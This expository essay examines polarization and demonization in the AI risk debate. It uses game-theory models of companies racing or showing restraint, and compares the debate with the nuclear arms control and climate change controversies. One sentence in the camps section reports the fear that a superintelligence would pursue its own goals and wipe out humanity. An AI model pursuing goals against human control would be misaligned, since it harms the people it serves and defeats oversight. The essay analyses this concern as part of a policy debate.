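# Polarization and demonization in the AI risk debate and their effects on coordination

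## What polarization is and how it could block coordination

Polarization is the division of people into groups that hold opposed opinions, dislike one another, or both. Political scientists mostly study it among parties and voters. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the groups are loose camps of researchers, company founders, investors and campaigners. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether governments should slow it down, and many of them also describe their opponents as dangerous, corrupt or deluded.

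It is harder to tell whether this hostility affects more than the tone of the debate. Some of the dangers may call for coordination, in which actors restrain themselves or work together because they expect others to do the same. Hostility could weaken that expectation, but only under conditions that can be described fairly precisely with a simple model.

### The three camps

AI safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want it regulated, slowed or stopped. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each camp and uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, to represent the safety advocates. MIRI fears that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in virtually every field, would pursue its own goals and wipe out humanity, perhaps only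 as a side effect. It wants an internationally coordinated halt or strict limits before anyone builds one. Others in the camp ask for less. *The Age of AI Anxiety*, by the policy analyst Lam Tran (2025), lists their more usual demands as licences for the most advanced models, compulsory audits before release and an international body of safety standards.

Accelerationists think faster AI development does more good than harm, and they oppose most new limits on it. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, holds that everything good follows from growth and that more technology can solve any material problem. This camp fears stagnation, regulators who overreach, and the loss of economic and geopolitical leadership. It prefers voluntary industry standards to law. Some of its members also object to how safety advocates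 argue. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for the website of their company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with critics who tell them their work will destroy the world, but can find no standard argument to answer.

AI ethics critics stress the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and they often distrust both other camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to have the right to refuse it. Tran defines the camp more broadly, including scholars such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and would apply consumer protection and antitrust law to it. Most of these critics worry that power will concentrate in a few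 companies while everyone else argues about utopia and apocalypse. All three camps took shape between 2014 and 2023, and many people belong to none of them or to more than one.

### Disagreement, dislike and demonization

Issue polarization means that people's positions on a question move apart, or line up with party or camp. MIRI's call for a worldwide halt and Andreessen's rejection of new limits are near opposite ends of the AI debate. The general public appears less divided. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country survey that asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was broad and did not vary with political ideology, though it was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk. Such a general question could conceal sharp disputes over particular laws.

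Affective polarization means people come to dislike and distrust the other side, however far apart their positions are. Safety advocates and ethics critics both favour regulation, but many of them distrust each other's motives. Tran thinks divisions between these two camps have often stalled regulation and left accelerationists unopposed.

Negative polarization means that people oppose a proposal because the other side supports it. For example, an accelerationist might have no objection to a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, but oppose it after hearing that a safety group wrote it. This reaction can be reasonable. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, observed that people often judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power, even when there are good arguments for it. He considers this a useful habit in a world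 where people seeking power invent justifications after the fact.

Demonization means describing opponents as malicious or acting in bad faith, rather than just wrong. An online post from the safety side, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize* people in the AI industry, asks why its readers lack "the guts to vilify" the industry's leaders, developers and investors. On the other side, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Andreessen often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and links concern for safety and equality with an authoritarian wish to take away people's freedom. Calling a prediction unfalsifiable is harsh but does not demonize anyone, because the criticism is of the argument. Calling someone an enemy is not always demonization either. In *How to think about enemies*, Gabriel Alfour defines enemies as groups with lasting contradictory interests who expect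 no early compromise, and he insists that the word does not mean "evil".

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are building AI systems that might get out of control. Each has to choose between restraint (slower work and more testing) and racing before it can see what the other chose. The table shows the payoffs for one company, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
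|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 7 | 4 |

The numbers are illustrative. A company that races alone wins the market, but it gets 7 instead of 10 because it also faces the extra danger it has created.

Suppose the company thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, since it yields 10 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. The company does better by showing restraint when 10*p* > 4 + 3*p*, or *p* > 4/7 (about 0.57). Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies show restraint and one in which both race. Both companies prefer mutual restraint, but each will show restraint only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

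Hostility enters through that confidence. Assume that a good-faith rival will restrain and a bad-faith rival will race whatever it has promised. The company puts the probability of good faith at 0.6, just above the threshold, so it restrains, expecting 6.0 where racing would bring 5.8. Then the rival's chief executive publicly calls the company a menace run by liars. Good-faith rivals sometimes talk like that too, but suppose that a bad-faith one is twice as likely to. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new level of trust:

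0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.43

Restraint is now worth about 4.3 to the company and racing about 5.3, so the company races. The payoffs have not changed, and the rival may have been acting in good faith all along.

The collapse is abrupt because trust began close to the threshold. If trust had started at 0.9, the same statement would have lowered it only to 0.82, and it would have taken three such statements, each independent evidence, to push it below 4/7. A statement that both kinds of rival are equally likely to make should not change trust at all, so an insult carries little information in an industry where all rivals insult each other.

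However, the example leaves out two things that make matters worse. First, a real good-faith rival would show restraint only if it expected the company to do the same, so it has a reason to race once it realizes that the company trusts it less. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) reviews similar models of war, in which fear of the other side can produce a conflict that neither wanted. In these models, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap both sides in lasting conflict. Second, demonization may make losing seem worse to a company. If it comes to see its rival as evil, showing restraint while the rival races might be worth −10 to it instead of 0, and the trust it needs before it will show restraint rises from 0.57 to 0.82.

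If the 7 is changed to 12, racing alone is worth more than joint restraint. Racing is then worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 8*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint for every possible *p*. Even a company certain of its rival's restraint would race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies end up with 4 although both could have had 10. Each company races however much it trusts the other, so neither insults nor courtesy would change the outcome, and demonization can break coordination only where the outcome depends on trust.

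A prisoner's dilemma that the same players face repeatedly may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. With the numbers above, suppose the rival shows restraint until the company first races, and then races forever. The company gains 2 by racing today and loses 6 in every later round, so restraint is worthwhile as long as the company values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. Trust matters here, as in a stag hunt, because the company has to believe that its rival will keep showing restraint. Askell and colleagues expect distrust between AI companies to worsen the problem because fewer companies will expect others to return their cooperation.

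### Which game describes AI

Researchers disagree about this, and most of their models concern states, not companies. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a claim that the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. They reject the claim, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a race to superintelligence threatens every participant with war, loss of control or the ruin of its own political institutions, so a state confident that its rival would hold back would not want to race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other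 has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same.

The worse an AI race would be, the less trust actors need to avoid it, at least if they agree about how bad it would be. This makes it harder to believe both that a race would be disastrous and that harsh words could easily start one.

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), whether two states race or pause depends on how much they fear losing control. The winner of a race has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the model gives two thresholds. Regardless of how much they trust each other, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, and both pause if it would be more than about 8.9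 times as bad. The paper calls the range between these thresholds the "Trust" world, where either outcome is stable and diplomacy determines which one occurs. A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a US research organization, presents a third model. According to Roussel and colleagues, it bridges the two pictures by allowing for returns earned along the way and for different beliefs about costs and timing. These models can't establish which game the companies are playing, but they show that the dispute about how dangerous AI is and the dispute about whether hostility matters are connected. An accelerationist who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to think that less hostility would make companies slow down, or that they should slow down.

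### Is promoting enmity itself a risk?

In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026) argues that some people who campaign against AI risk are increasing it. He says that promoting enmity leads to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe, because groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to try. He distinguishes enmity from conflict, which can be constructive when the parties are still looking for a solution that suits both. What he calls a "bad vibe" is a raised estimate that other parties are acting in bad faith, which is equivalent to a drop in the estimate that fell from 0.6 to 0.43 above.

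Critch's point applies even when people are honest, because someone who sincerely believes that two leaders hate each other can still decide how often to mention it, and to whom. His public example was a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known safety advocate, told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch did not think they would. He was also struck that hardly anyone had objected to the post as harmful, rather than as mistaken. He admitted that it is hard to judge how much enmity a remark creates, and whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm.

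Several readers answered that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group already being treated as an enemy is worse off not knowing it and should be told. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but denied that Yudkowsky was giving one, since in other posts Yudkowsky had attacked both Hegseth and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. One reader thought Critch had misread the post, and that it was in effect a warning to political leaders in general about AI leaders in general. Another thought the relationship between Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, obviously went beyond ordinary competition. He thought officials who plan on the two men cooperating are making a mistake, and that staying silent out of politeness would prolong it.

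Another commenter replied more bluntly that anyone building a thing that will probably kill everyone has to be stopped, and that if they will not stop voluntarily, they are enemies, whatever their intentions. Others answered that one can try to stop people without calling them murderers, and that people who hear themselves called evil may stop listening.

In the two-company game, if the rival is going to race, a warning raises the company's payoff from 0 to 4. If the rival was going to restrain, a false warning lowers the company's payoff from 10 to 7 and the rival's from 10 to 0, and if the distrust becomes mutual, both end up with 4. Accuracy therefore matters a lot, and a norm against all talk of enmity would suppress useful warnings along with harmful ones. The game doesn't support habitually assuming bad faith and saying so loudly, either. Some of Alfour's readers took a middle position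 when he named Greenpeace as an enemy of people who favour nuclear power. They wanted anyone who makes such an accusation to cite evidence, as a journalist would. Alfour rejected this as a selective demand that would bias a community towards thinking well of everyone.

### Telling cause from result

Hostility might do damage in three areas. Legislators or voters could reject a measure because of who supports it. Recruitment to AI safety work could also suffer, though commenters under Critch's post disagreed about this. One thought that calling AI developers evil drives away researchers who might otherwise change their minds, while another saw little point in persuading individuals to quit when others would be ready to replace them. Hostility could also make AI companies less willing to cooperate with each other, which is the case the game describes most directly.

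The main difficulty in proving all three is that hostility can result from a conflict of interest as well as cause it. When two companies trade insults and then race, an outside observer can't tell whether the insults contributed to the race. If the lone racer's payoff is 7, the insults may have destroyed a restraint that would otherwise have held. If it is 12, the companies were going to race anyway, and they insult each other because they are competitors or because having a villain gives them a good excuse to race.

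The AI debate already contains a dispute of this form. Ngo wrote that safety advocates, by seeking money and influence on an unusual scale, had provoked reactions that included the rise of an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI. Mike Levine, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejected the idea that safety advocates had created the conflict. He wrote that any power-seeking on their part "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", because the industry had always had commercial reasons to resist oversight. Opposition became organized after safety advocates gained influence, which fits both accounts. Even in Levine's account, the advocates' conduct played some role, because organized opposition affects a legislature differently than latent opposition does.

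Researchers who study party politics face the same problem. In *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) had to review both the causes and the effects of partisan dislike. Some kinds of evidence can separate cause from effect. An experiment can show people the same proposal with and without a hostile message, which changes the words but not the interests at stake. Timing helps when the hostility clearly came before any clash of interests, or long after it. Comparisons help when rivals with similar interests treated each other differently, or when bitter enemies still cooperated.

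## The nuclear debate, 1945 to 1991

The nuclear debate allows some of these comparisons. For more than forty years, its camps accused each other of disloyalty or of risking war. During the same period, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several limits on nuclear weapons, even though they regarded each other as mortal enemies.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the panel. The *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) advised against developing the bomb because the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed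 any military advantage. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but did not condemn the people who wanted it.

Edward Teller, the physicist who most wanted the hydrogen bomb, thought that somebody would build it sooner or later and that the United States had better be first. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, quotes his later explanation, "I am afraid of ignorance", and the reply of his opponent Hans Bethe that he would have been happy to remain ignorant. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case, Teller, the physicist Ernest Lawrence and the AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss lobbied hard in private against the panel's advice. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to proceed.

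Almost four years later, in December 1953, the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance on the basis of 24 allegations. Nearly all were about his links with Communists, but one was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He asked for a hearing. In May 1954 two of the three board members recommended that he lose his clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed by four votes to one (*Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review*, Physics Today, 2026).

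The commissioners in the majority did not think they were punishing Oppenheimer for an opinion. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes their complaint of "falsehoods, evasions and misrepresentations", and he admitted under oath that he had impeded an espionage investigation by refusing to name an acquaintance. The historian Priscilla McMillan, whose book History News Network reviewed, considers the case purely punitive and personal. Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, orchestrated it, and FBI agents bugged Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyer. His clearance would have lapsed with his contract soon afterwards anyway. The AEC had known of most of his Communist associations when it cleared him in 1947, so later quarrels over policy probably revived the case.

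The hearing may have affected what scientists were willing to say afterwards. It cannot explain the failure to stop the hydrogen bomb, because Truman had settled that question long before. Kai Bird, one of Oppenheimer's biographers, believes the hearing warned all scientists against entering politics as public intellectuals, according to Axios' *Oppenheimer revealed the human and political sides of science* (2023). The sociologist Charles Thorpe, as Distillations summarizes him, argues that it reduced scientists to technical experts with no standing on moral or political questions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* reports that 494 of the laboratory's scientists protested at the time, at some risk to their careers. The press, however, supported the verdict almost unanimously, according to the American Physical Society's *June 29, 1954*.

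It is hard to measure how far the hearing silenced scientists, but Bridger's history suggests that it did not exclude Oppenheimer's allies for long. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower wanted more scientific advice, and Bethe and Rabi were among those who gave it. They and their colleagues had more influence than Teller, and Bridger thinks they were arguably responsible for Eisenhower's support for a pause in testing and for test ban talks from 1958. Most of them worked through official channels and kept their objections private, which partly fits Thorpe's account. Public dissent remained risky even for advisers who were not accused of disloyalty. When a few advisers openly opposed President Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, he dismantled the whole advisory system.

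### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954, a month before the Oppenheimer hearing opened, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific produced a far larger explosion than its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The accident made fallout a worldwide concern and led the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others to call in 1955 for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how 22 scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 at Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village where the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton had an estate.

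The conferences that followed were informal and attracted little publicity. Participants came as individuals rather than as government representatives, though some governments, including China's, controlled their delegations closely. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organization for years, thought that meeting mattered as much as the subjects discussed. Some of the discussions changed minds. In his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how American participants worked to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defences should be limited. They argued that each side would feel safe only if it could still retaliate after an attack, an idea the Soviet scientists did not accept at first.

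Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks suspected it of serving Western imperialism. A US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of the conferences in 1961. These accusations hampered Pugwash's work. The organizers broke with Eaton because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet, and then struggled to replace his money. The US group estimated that it needed $50,000 in 1963, but in most years it had about half that, according to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred some government arms control advisers from meeting Soviet scientists separately under Pugwash auspices. Still, the conferences continued. At times the American participants kept in close touch with the White House, which made their Soviet colleagues take them more seriously.

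In February 1958 Teller and the chemist Linus Pauling debated nuclear testing on live television. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says one side at the time saw a treaty as the only way to peace, while the other saw continued tests as necessary for freedom and national security. Both superpowers stopped testing that November, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

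The editor and peace campaigner Norman Cousins then became a go-between. According to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Cousins offered in November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, to visit the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on President Kennedy's behalf. He overcame Khrushchev's suspicions of Kennedy, then persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech, which Cousins helped to write. Negotiations opened in Moscow in July 1963, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones. Allen Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings to study Cousins's visits, considers his role small but important, and overlooked.

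According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, Khrushchev was ready to sign once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. This explanation depends less on trust, but the two accounts are compatible. If underground tests were enough, each side gave up less by accepting a ban, and Cousins could help with the remaining doubt about whether the other side was sincere. In the two-company game, too, each player needs less trust when restraint means giving up less.

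Mistrust nevertheless narrowed the treaty. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, American opponents of a full ban exaggerated how easily the Soviets could hide underground explosions, claiming that testing in a huge cavern could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would be spies. The resulting treaty reduced fallout but allowed the arms race to continue through underground testing.

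Historians differ on how much credit Pugwash deserves. In the literature review that Karnofsky summarizes, people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences directly credit the conferences. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Kraft and colleagues are more cautious because many records remain classified, private conversations leave few traces, and participants or people close to them wrote several of the existing histories. They think Pugwash probably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. The physicist von Hippel, in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), adds that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. On that view, private contacts and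 public protest may have depended on each other.

### The freeze campaign

The US nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea came from Americans in both parties. An organizer interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* first heard of it in 1979 as an amendment by a Republican senator, Mark Hatfield. Late that year Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, urged peace groups to unite behind a freeze by both countries instead of the one-sided American moratorium that several favoured. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the organizers then carefully courted the mainstream, even putting their headquarters in St. Louis to stay away from East Coast activist circles.

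On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country up to then. The Reagan administration, which was building up its nuclear forces, saw the protest as a threat to its plans and to the president's re-election. Officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies joined a group to organize the response. On substance, they argued that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and leave the United States open to nuclear blackmail.

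Reagan also attacked the motives behind the campaign. In October 1982 he told veterans' groups that it was the work of people "who want the weakening of America and so are manipulating honest people". In November he said that foreign agents had helped to instigate it. He demonized the organizers but not their followers, whom he described as sincere but deceived. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet government directed or manipulated the movement, and released a declassified version of its report in March 1983. The Soviet Union did try to influence Western peace movements, so Reagan's suspicion had some basis, but he claimed much more than the evidence supported.

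The charge did not visibly reduce public support. A month after the veterans' speech, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot. In five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent, almost the same as in six polls from 1982. Support might have been higher if Reagan had not made the charge, but it did not collapse. In spring 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one.

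Support in Congress probably depended more on party and on the administration's defence plans than on who had organized the rallies. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won the election. A book excerpt published by Macmillan attributes much of the movement's decline to his victory and to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield he had announced in March 1983. The shield offered frightened voters protection that did not require trusting Moscow. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the sociologist David Meyer stresses how politicians took up the freeze and diluted it as the campaign moved from the streets into Congress.

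### Who ended the missile deadlock?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Lawrence Wittner, a historian sympathetic to the disarmament movement, gives public pressure much of the credit. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he dates its influence to 1981, when West European leaders pressed a divided administration to resume missile talks. By April 1982 Reagan was saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), which Wittner cites, also finds that protest pushed American governments towards arms control.

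Reagan's remark to Shultz is good evidence that he felt the pressure. But he could have relieved it with a much smaller concession, and he kept pursuing the abolition of nuclear weapons even though the idea horrified Shultz and other officials. His persistence is hard to explain unless he believed in abolition himself, so his own views may have determined how he responded to the pressure.

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, said in 1992 that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner attributes a similar view to the historian John Lewis Gaddis. He counters it by citing Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders, who denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denials are some evidence against this view, although few leaders would readily admit to being intimidated.

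The timing suggests that Gorbachev broke the deadlock. Reagan had been in office since 1981, and the freeze campaign peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the deadlock lasted until after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August. According to The Nation, he signalled at the 1986 Reykjavík summit that he would accept Reagan's "zero option", under which neither side would keep intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Wittner and Evangelista don't dispute his importance, but they argue that Western campaigners and scientists helped to shape his thinking. Gorbachev himself said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. If Wittner and Evangelista are right, the movement may have had more effect in Moscow than in Washington.

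Hostility between the two governments didn't prevent the treaty either. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. The phrase may have made Soviet leaders more fearful at the time, but it didn't stop either side from cooperating once its interests and leaders had changed.

### Nuclear power

Some opponents of nuclear weapons, including several Pugwash scientists, strongly supported nuclear power, as Lodovica Clavarino points out in her contribution to Evangelista and colleagues' forum. From the 1970s, however, many environmental groups treated nuclear weapons and nuclear power as parts of the same danger. In West Germany the anti-nuclear movement helped to found the Green party in 1980, and rejection of nuclear power became part of the party's identity. Supporters of nuclear power often dismissed opponents as irrational or hostile to progress. Germany closed its last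 three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis and when many people elsewhere had come to value nuclear power for its low carbon emissions.

The opposition's effect on construction is harder to determine. American orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. France kept building despite large protests. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He attributed much of the difference to institutions, which gave opponents more chances to obstruct a plant in some countries than in others.

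Opposition could also raise costs through delay and stricter rules, so cost is not a wholly separate explanation. But costs rose for other reasons too. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the increase in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Safety regulations explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Hostility between the camps may have made compromise on safety or siting harder, but cheap reactors and fewer accidents would probably have mattered more to the industry than a more civil debate.

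### How far the comparison reaches

The nuclear case resembles AI most closely in relations between governments. Two states that fear each other's AI programmes face the same kind of doubt that Cousins's messages addressed, and private contact between their scientists could reduce it even while politicians trade insults in public. The comparison is weaker for companies, because three governments could bind every weapons laboratory under their control in 1963, whereas an agreement among some AI companies leaves others free to race. However, a legislature can restrain rival companies that would never trust one another, provided that hostility does not block the law first.

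The nuclear danger was also easier to agree on. Teller and Oppenheimer both knew that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but they disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do if the United States held back. In the AI debate, the camps disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all. Fallout from nuclear tests frightened ordinary people, and foreign governments could detect the tests. A dangerous ability in an AI model may neither alarm the public nor be detectable by other governments until someone uses it.

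Finally, hardly anyone outside the military and its suppliers lost anything when a missile warehouse closed. An AI model is a product, with customers who like it and investors who expect a return, so in that respect it is more like a nuclear reactor than a warhead. Sales income increases what a company gains by racing while the other holds back, perhaps enough to turn the two-company game into a prisoner's dilemma.

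## How climate change became a partisan issue, 1988 to 2025

Fossil fuels, like AI models, are products with customers and investors, so limits on them cost somebody money. Even so, Republicans and Democrats in American politics had little conflict over climate change at first. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was warming the planet. According to Grist's *Poll*, bills to limit emissions had plenty of cosponsors, and the administration of George H. W. Bush, a Republican, was eager to work with Democrats on energy.

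### How the gap grew

Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990 Democrats and Republicans were almost equally worried about global warming and five other environmental problems. Guber combined each person's answers into a worry score from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about 1.0 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010. By 2010 global warming divided the parties more than any other national problem in her comparison, including health care and illegal immigration.

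Gallup has also regularly asked when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the percentage in each party who answered that the effects had already begun. The 1997 and 2008 figures come from *Climate-Change Views* (Dunlap, 2008), the 2001 and 2010 figures from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), and the March 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

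| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2008 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

The gap widened mostly because the Democratic figure rose by 36 points, while the Republican figure fell by 19. The Republican figure fell most steeply between 2008 and 2010, during a recession and the first two years of Barack Obama's presidency. The parties ended up even further apart on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans blamed human activity. In 2026, the figures were 90 and 28 percent.

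Each poll had different respondents, so part of the gap may come from voters who switched parties without changing their views on climate. Guber also found the parties moving apart on air pollution and the loss of rainforests, which suggests that something broader than the climate debate contributed. Ideology hardly mattered to views on AI regulation in the seven-country survey, but Guber's comparison with 1990 shows that such an issue can become a party issue within twenty years.

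### Organized doubt

The best-known explanation is that industry and its allies manufactured the disagreement. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a few senior American physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and then global warming. Three of them had founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men could stall regulation without winning the scientific argument, as long as the public thought scientists still disagreed.

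McCright and Dunlap describe a wider campaign. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, began to challenge climate science. They promoted a small number of dissenting scientists, and reporters who wanted to present both sides gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field warranted. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders took up the same claims.

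If people were learning about climate change from rival sources, education should widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because educated people follow more political news. McCright and Dunlap tested this with ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, 79 percent of those with a college degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59 percent of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45 and 40 percent. Of the Republicans who said they understood the issue very well, 37 percent thought warming had begun, compared with 44 percent of those who claimed to understand it less well.

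That pattern fits a campaign of doubt, but it would also appear if people were following their party's politicians. The polls measured what people believed, not which claims they had heard. The timing also fits an industry campaign less well. McCright and Dunlap themselves report that after 1997 many fossil fuel companies, with the "glaring exception" of ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science, and nearly all of the gap opened after that. Think tanks and politicians continued, so industry may have helped to start a dispute that could then go on without it. *Climate Change Denial Skepticism*, a literature review, traces how denial became part of some Americans' political and religious identities, which would help it outlast its first sponsors.

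### Cues from party leaders

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think that accounts of manufactured doubt leave out much of what Republican voters heard about climate change. In *Unbalanced*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that often criticizes the environmental movement, they argue that even mainstream conservative outlets carried less denial than people assume. In their view, Republicans mostly heard warnings about climate change from Democratic politicians, whom they already distrusted.

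Merkley and Stecula tested this idea in *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and compared these with an automated analysis of news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They then ran an experiment that varied the party cues shown to 3,000 Americans recruited online. The results supported the view that the cues themselves change opinion.

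This is negative polarization, and it can happen even when the messenger is not hostile. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, could put Republicans off simply because of who he was. Dislike between the parties presumably strengthens the effect. In a 2023 poll that Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* cites, 93 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable view of the Republican Party, compared with 13 percent of Republicans.

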